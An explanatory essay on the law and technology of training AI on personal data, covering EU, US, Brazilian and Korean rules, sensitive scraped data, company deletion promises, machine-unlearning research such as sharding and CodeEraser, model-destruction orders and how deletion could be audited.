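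Member states removed the clause from their draft in April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the removal as final. On October 21 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a position that restored the clause as Article 88 bis.

Under the Council's text, companies could use personal data to develop and run AI without consent if they had a legitimate interest. Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that they would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. They would also have to offer safeguards and a right to object, whatever legal basis they used.

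In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. It is largely right about the safeguards, but companies would not win automatically if the balancing test remains. The greater risk is that regulators and judges would treat a clause written specially for AI as a hint about which interests should prevail.

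A change to the rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, could matter just as much. The Council would keep the definition of personal data but add that pseudonymised data isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. If an AI company bought a failed start-up's emails with the names replaced, the GDPR might then not apply to its use of them, provided it couldn't work out who wrote them from the many other clues that email archives contain.

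None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in October.

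### The United States, Brazil and South Korea

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, and these typically let people opt out of the sale of their data, targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling. None of these opt-outs clearly covers a company that trains a model on its own users' posts. Many of the laws require consent for sensitive data, such as health information, but exclude much publicly available data.

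Some states have begun to address AI directly. California amended its privacy act, effective 2025, to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which is close to the EDPB's view. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to say in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models, but this requirement gives people no new right to refuse the training.

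The Federal Trade Commission mainly acts when a company misleads people. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, then turned it on by default for most of them. Everalbum had also used their photos to develop its technology, and had to delete the resulting models. The agency is much less likely to act against an American company that openly says it trains on user data than against one that breaks a promise to its users.

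Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR. On July 2, 2024, before any court had ruled, the country's regulator used it to order Meta to suspend training on Brazilians' personal data or pay 50,000 reais a day. The regulator objected to Meta's legal basis for the training, the lack of clear information, the difficulty of opting out and the use of children's posts. It lifted the ban on August 30 after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its opt-out form, open the form to people without accounts and exclude under-18s for the time being. Adults still had to opt out if they didn't want Meta to train on their data.

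In South Korea's best-known case, the start-up Scatter Lab used private messages to build a chatbot called Lee Luda. The messages came from its apps, which analyzed people's conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. Users complained that the chatbot revealed names and addresses. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company about 103 million won (roughly $93,000). Scatter Lab had told users that it might use their data to develop "new services", but the regulator found that this didn't amount to consent to using the data for a chatbot.

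The Korean regulator is more permissive about open web pages. Its 2024 guidance accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for training on public data. But Korean law requires the company's interest to "clearly" outweigh the individual's, which is stricter than the GDPR's wording, though neither law specifies how to measure the difference.

### Is a right to object enough?

Supporters of an opt-out argue that the GDPR never made consent the normal condition for using data, and that the balancing test already protects people. The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the Cologne ruling convincing and consistent with the regulators' views. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both Article 88c and an exception for sensitive data that appears in training sets incidentally. A clear rule would especially help smaller companies, which can't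 afford years of litigation over the balancing test.

Opponents argue that the right to object does little for people who never hear about the training or hear too late. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right "largely theoretical" once data is part of a trained model, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. noyb adds that when a company publishes a model for download, as Meta has done with Llama, it can't recall the copies. Experiments with default settings also suggest that many people who don't object would not have agreed if asked.

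Whether the law requires opt-in consent should depend on whether the company can reach the people concerned. Meta can ask every user when they next open Instagram, so the case for opt-in is strong there, unless Meta can show that volunteers' posts wouldn't be enough. A company that crawls a billion pages can't ask everyone mentioned on them. A strict consent rule would make it remove all personal data or stop crawling. But most of those people will never object, because the company can't contact them. Filtering out names and addresses before training would protect them better than an opt-out they don't know about.

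Latvia raised a different objection in its comments on the omnibus, published by the Council of the EU (2026). The GDPR applies the same rules to every technology, and Latvia argued that an exception for AI alone would undermine this. A hospital's ordinary statistics program might then face stricter rules than an AI model that uses the same records.

### Scraped health data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other subjects. A company relying on legitimate interests to process such data also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or the person having "manifestly made public" the information.

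Someone who writes about her own diabetes on a public Instagram account has probably met that last condition. The Cologne court thought so, because an average user must know that anyone can read such a post. If her brother writes about her diabetes instead, she hasn't made anything public, but the court held that the ban wouldn't apply until she asked Meta or her brother to remove the information. This makes large-scale training possible, but it requires her to act on a post she may not know about.

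The Cologne court's reading also fits poorly with a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which the EDPB quotes. Under that judgment, if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items when it collects them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole dataset, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Read literally, that would outlaw almost any large web crawl. The Cologne judges weren't certain of their reading and said they would refer the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

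A leaked medical record, like the one a patient found in LAION-5B, is the clearest case. The patient didn't publish it, and a developer that finds it has no obvious exception to rely on. Under the Council's proposal, sensitive data could remain in a training set only if the developer hadn't meant to collect it. The developer would have to delete any it found or, if deletion wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The proposal would legalize accidental collection, and it could also reward developers for not looking very hard, unless regulators insist on a proper search.

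In *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, Boutet and Magnana (2025) point out that a model trained on real patient records could repeat patients' details, so a hospital can't treat the model as anonymous just because it shares the parameters and keeps the records. They studied small models trained on 928 hospital discharge summaries in which realistic substitutes had replaced the real identifiers.

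### Names and addresses in code comments

Programmers often sign their code. A comment at the top of a file may give the author's name and email address, which are personal data even in a public repository.

A developer of a coding model has a legitimate aim and needs code to pursue it. It is much harder to argue that the training data must identify who fixed a particular bug in 2019. The EDPB recommends replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones when the real ones don't matter to the training, and BigCode did something similar for StarCoder, using placeholders. Since this can be done, a company that leaves every name in place should have to explain why.

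Open-source licenses complicate this because most require credit. A programmer may want credit in every copy of her library but not want a chatbot to give out her email address. The company could keep her name in its stored copy of the code and replace it only in the version used for training. That would protect her privacy but make the model less likely to credit her.

A programmer may have copied a customer's home address from a real order into a test file to check that a form worked, and the customer doesn't know that the repository exists. The GDPR normally requires a company that gets personal data from someone else to tell the person it concerns. An exception applies when that would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB says companies may rely on it only when they fully meet its conditions. In practice a model developer will almost never contact the customer, so she can't use her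 right to object. Her interests weigh heavily because the address could expose her to harm, and it adds nothing to a coding model. If a filter could reasonably have caught the address, the developer would probably fail the necessity test, which comes before the balancing of interests.

The programmer who copied the address, or her employer, also needed a legal basis for publishing it and probably did not have one. The customer may find it easier to complain about either of them than about the AI company, because a search of public code can show who published the file.

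## Withdrawing data after it has been used

Suppose the customer does find her address in the test file and asks an AI company to delete it. Agreeing could mean removing the file from the account of the programmer who uploaded it, taking it out of stored training sets, leaving it out of future training, or changing the models already trained on it. Companies readily promise to remove the file from the account and often promise to leave it out of future training, but they rarely promise to change existing models.

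### What companies promise to delete

When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from the account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The company makes exceptions for legal and security reasons. According to its help pages, it also exempts conversations that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Copies in training sets could well fall under this last exception.

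Anthropic promises to leave deleted conversations out of future training, but doesn't promise to change models already trained on them. The five-year retention period also covers feedback that users send about Claude's answers.

| What the company deletes | Example of a promise | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The copy in the user's account | OpenAI removes a deleted chat at once | Copies in OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days, or longer under the exceptions |
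| The copy in a stored training set | BigCode leaves the code out of the next version of The Stack | Older versions and other people's downloads |
| The data's place in future training | Anthropic won't train on a deleted conversation | Models that Anthropic has already trained |
| The data's effect on existing models | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises this in its deletion terms | Everything the model learned from the data |

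Opt-outs mostly apply to future training because no separate part of the model holds one person's conversation. Each training step slightly changes a great many parameters, and every later step builds on the result, so the company can't just cut the conversation out. It would have to train the model again without it, which costs as much for one request as for ten thousand.

A promise to exclude withdrawn data only from future training can still end the data's influence eventually, because companies replace their models often. This happens if the company trains the next model from scratch on a dataset without the withdrawn data and retires the old model. The influence may continue if the company builds the new model on the old model's parameters or trains it on text the old model generated.

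### Retraining and shards

Retraining from scratch without the withdrawn data is called exact unlearning. It is the most reliable method but takes the most computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a version that takes less. The developer splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

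Suppose a company divides a million files into ten equal shards and trains a separate model on each. If a programmer withdraws one file, the company retrains only the model that used it, which takes about 10% of the original work. It can reduce the work further by training each model on its shard in ten slices and keeping a copy of the model after each slice. If the file was in the seventh slice, the company goes back to the copy it made after the sixth and repeats only the last four slices, or 4% of the original work.

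Sharding avoids less retraining as requests add up. If 20 people each withdraw one randomly placed file, the chance that a given shard contains none of those files is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average, the company has to retrain 8.8 of its ten models, which saves little compared with retraining all of them. In experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues handled deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image-recognition task.

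Sharding works poorly for large language models. With ten shards, each model learns from only a tenth of the data, so it would probably be much weaker than a single model trained on everything, and the company has to run all ten to get one answer. Copies are also a problem, because if five forks of a repository are in five different shards, deleting the original leaves the models trained on the other shards unchanged.

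A developer could instead isolate only the data that people are likely to withdraw. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has a shared base trained on public data and separate modules, each trained on one owner's private collection. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that module and the rest of the model keeps working. This suits a publisher or a hospital, but giving each of a billion chatbot users a module would be much harder.

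### Erasing secrets from code models

Approximate unlearning changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. The usual method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, lowering the probability that the model gives to the text it should forget. Applying it to a whole file can also damage the model's ability to write the ordinary code in that file.

Chu and colleagues designed a more selective method called CodeEraser. It lowers the probability of only the sensitive strings and continues normal training on the code around them. They also designed it to keep the model's predictions on other code close to the originals.

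The researchers tested it on five code models. For each model, they randomly chose 32 samples of code the model had memorised that contained sensitive details such as email addresses, IP addresses and keys. They erased the sensitive strings, repeated the experiment five times with different samples and averaged the results. They then measured coding ability with HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks.

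| Model (parameters) | Correctly predicted tokens, before and after | HumanEval score kept with CodeEraser | HumanEval score kept with plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small (110 million) | 99.7% → 18.7% | 102.1% | 64.1% |
| CodeParrot (1.5 billion) | 99.7% → 15.2% | 89.0% | 55.4% |
| CodeGen-Mono (350 million) | 99.3% → 45.1% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| CodeGen-Mono (2 billion) | 99.9% → 31.7% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
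| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 96.3% → 8.5% | 99.99% | 71.4% |

Memorisation fell by between 83% and 94%, averaged over four measures. For Qwen, the erasure took about 25 minutes on four graphics processors, or 47 seconds per sample. The 102% for the smallest model is probably noise, because that model solved only about 3.5% of the tasks on its first attempt even before the erasure.

CodeEraser's results are impressive for a small number of secrets, but when the researchers erased 256 or 512 samples from CodeParrot instead of 32, the model's coding scores fell noticeably. They counted 376,740 training samples containing sensitive strings that CodeParrot-small had memorised. CodeEraser is therefore better suited to occasional requests than to cleaning up a model whose developer never filtered the data.

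Their test for success is also lenient for keys. They counted a string as forgotten if the model predicted it no better than unseen code, but these models predict roughly half the tokens in unseen code correctly. A model that had never seen a random key should get very little of it right. The smaller CodeGen model passed with 45% of tokens correct, so it could still have a good part of some keys memorized.

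Someone also has to specify what to erase. Chu and colleagues used a pattern-matching tool to find the strings, so they could miss a password with no recognizable format. Boutet and Magnana's method, SANI, starts from a list of forbidden terms. It randomly resets half the neurons in a model's last layer, then retrains the model without having it predict anything on the list. They found that the number of forbidden terms in the output fell drastically after one pass through the data, though they tested only models of about 110 and 124 million parameters. The retraining also requires training data, so a company that has deleted its dataset may find it harder to remove the terms from the model.

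### Forgotten material can return

A model that no longer outputs a passage may still contain it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had been trained to unlearn a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the remaining facts, which couldn't be inferred from the retraining data. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on some of them shouldn't have restored the others.

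Unlearned material can also return by accident. Companies often quantize a model, which means rounding its parameters to fewer digits so that it needs less memory. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge, but heavy rounding raised this to 83%. The researchers attribute this to the methods changing the parameters only slightly, so that rounding cancels many of the changes.

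CodeEraser also makes small changes to protect other abilities, so it could have the same weakness, but Chu and colleagues didn't test for this. Neither of the other experiments used random keys, which may be easier or harder to recover than facts and prose.

Deletion can itself create a privacy risk. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen et al., 2021) showed that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion can sometimes tell which record was removed, much as they could by comparing an old clone of a repository with the cleaned version. This happened even when the developer had retrained the model without the record, so the problem isn't limited to approximate unlearning methods.

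### Filters on outputs

A company can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. GitHub Copilot has an optional filter that compares suggestions with public code and hides close matches. OpenAI accepts requests to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. Filters are cheap, take effect quickly, and don't harm the model's other abilities.

Output filters also block text they shouldn't. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Filtering a common name affects everyone who has it. Filters that look for an exact string can also miss it when it is written in capitals or with spaces between the characters.

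The company has to keep some record of the customer's address to block it, which conflicts with the aim of deleting it. A filter also protects only the service it runs on. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the model itself. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, and it is meant to stop companies from profiting from data they obtained illegally. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces the US Federal Trade Commission's use of it to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithm derived even partly from that data.

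In the Everalbum case, the photo app company misled users about face recognition and indefinitely kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete those photos and gave it ninety days to destroy the models. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. Mintz takes this as proof that such orders lead to the destruction of algorithms, but the evidence is the company's own report.

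Mintz lists later orders against the weight-loss company WW and its children's app Kurbo, the education platform Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission told the company to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct outside companies to do the same. The main complaint was about how the system treated people, not about broken promises over data. The legal study *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants are increasingly applying the remedy well beyond unlawfully collected data.

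The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face-recognition models. The settlement didn't require any deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open.

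Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted three million photos, then told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The company didn't answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. Clarifai had held the photos for about twelve years, so it could already have gained most of the benefit from them.

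None of these orders destroyed a large general-purpose model. A face-recognition model built from one app's photos is closely tied to the misused data, while one user's emails are a tiny fraction of a chatbot's training data. Most judges would consider it disproportionate to destroy the chatbot over those emails. The argument for destruction is much stronger when a company has misused millions of people's data. Even Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models trained on them.

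### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement had requested the order, hoping to find evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers using the API without a zero-data-retention agreement. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. According to Dataconomy, Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections and pointed out that OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep data when the law required. The publishers wanted OpenAI to keep user data, but the Times also wanted the company to destroy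 every model trained on the newspaper's work.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed websites, most of them small news sites.

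An American who deleted a chat about her divorce in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI was still storing chats like hers in late October. The company said that only a small legal and security team could open them, that it would use them only to meet legal obligations, and that it wasn't giving them to the Times at that point. Nothing suggests that it trained on them. OpenAI hadn't strictly broken its promise to delete chats, which had an exception for legal duties, but few users would have guessed that the exception could apply to almost everyone at once.

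### Checking that data is gone

To confirm that a company has deleted a file, outsiders would have to rule out a copy in every backup, log and dataset. This is especially hard in Z.ai's case because, as Stan notes, only Z.ai has the key to the archives that ZCode uploaded. xAI has promised to delete Grok Build uploads, but outsiders largely have to take its word for that too.

Tests such as canaries and membership inference can miss a record that the model has memorized, so they can't prove that a company left a particular file out. The parameters alone can't prove it either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) showed that training on different datasets can produce the same model, so an auditor has to check the procedure that produced the parameters.

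An audit can check whether a company has deleted data if the auditor has access to the storage systems, the records of how the company built each dataset and the logs of its training runs. The auditor could open ordinary accounts, plant marked conversations, delete them and later search the company's backups and training sets for the markers. If the company didn't know which accounts were tests, it couldn't treat them differently. The audit would still miss copies on any system the company didn't disclose, and it would provide little evidence of what happened after the auditor left.

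Audits like this also require the company to be able to search its own data. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their claim that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their articles. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of "making misrepresentations" about its ability to search. These are one side's allegations, and the case was still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If the allegations are true, OpenAI would have a harder time arguing that it can't find a person's data in a training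 set.

Published client code, such as that of Grok Build and ZCode, shows what the current program can send but not what the company's servers did with earlier uploads. Users also need to know that the program they install matches the published source. They can build the program from that source themselves or compare the installed copy with a build that others can reproduce exactly.

A zero-data-retention contract avoids most of the difficulty, because there should be nothing to delete. OpenAI says the preservation order didn't affect customers with these contracts, since it had none of their chats stored. A customer can sue if the provider breaks the contract, but would first have to discover the breach. A traffic recording can't reveal it, so the customer still needs an audit of the provider's servers. Ordinary consumers usually can't get either the contract or the audit.
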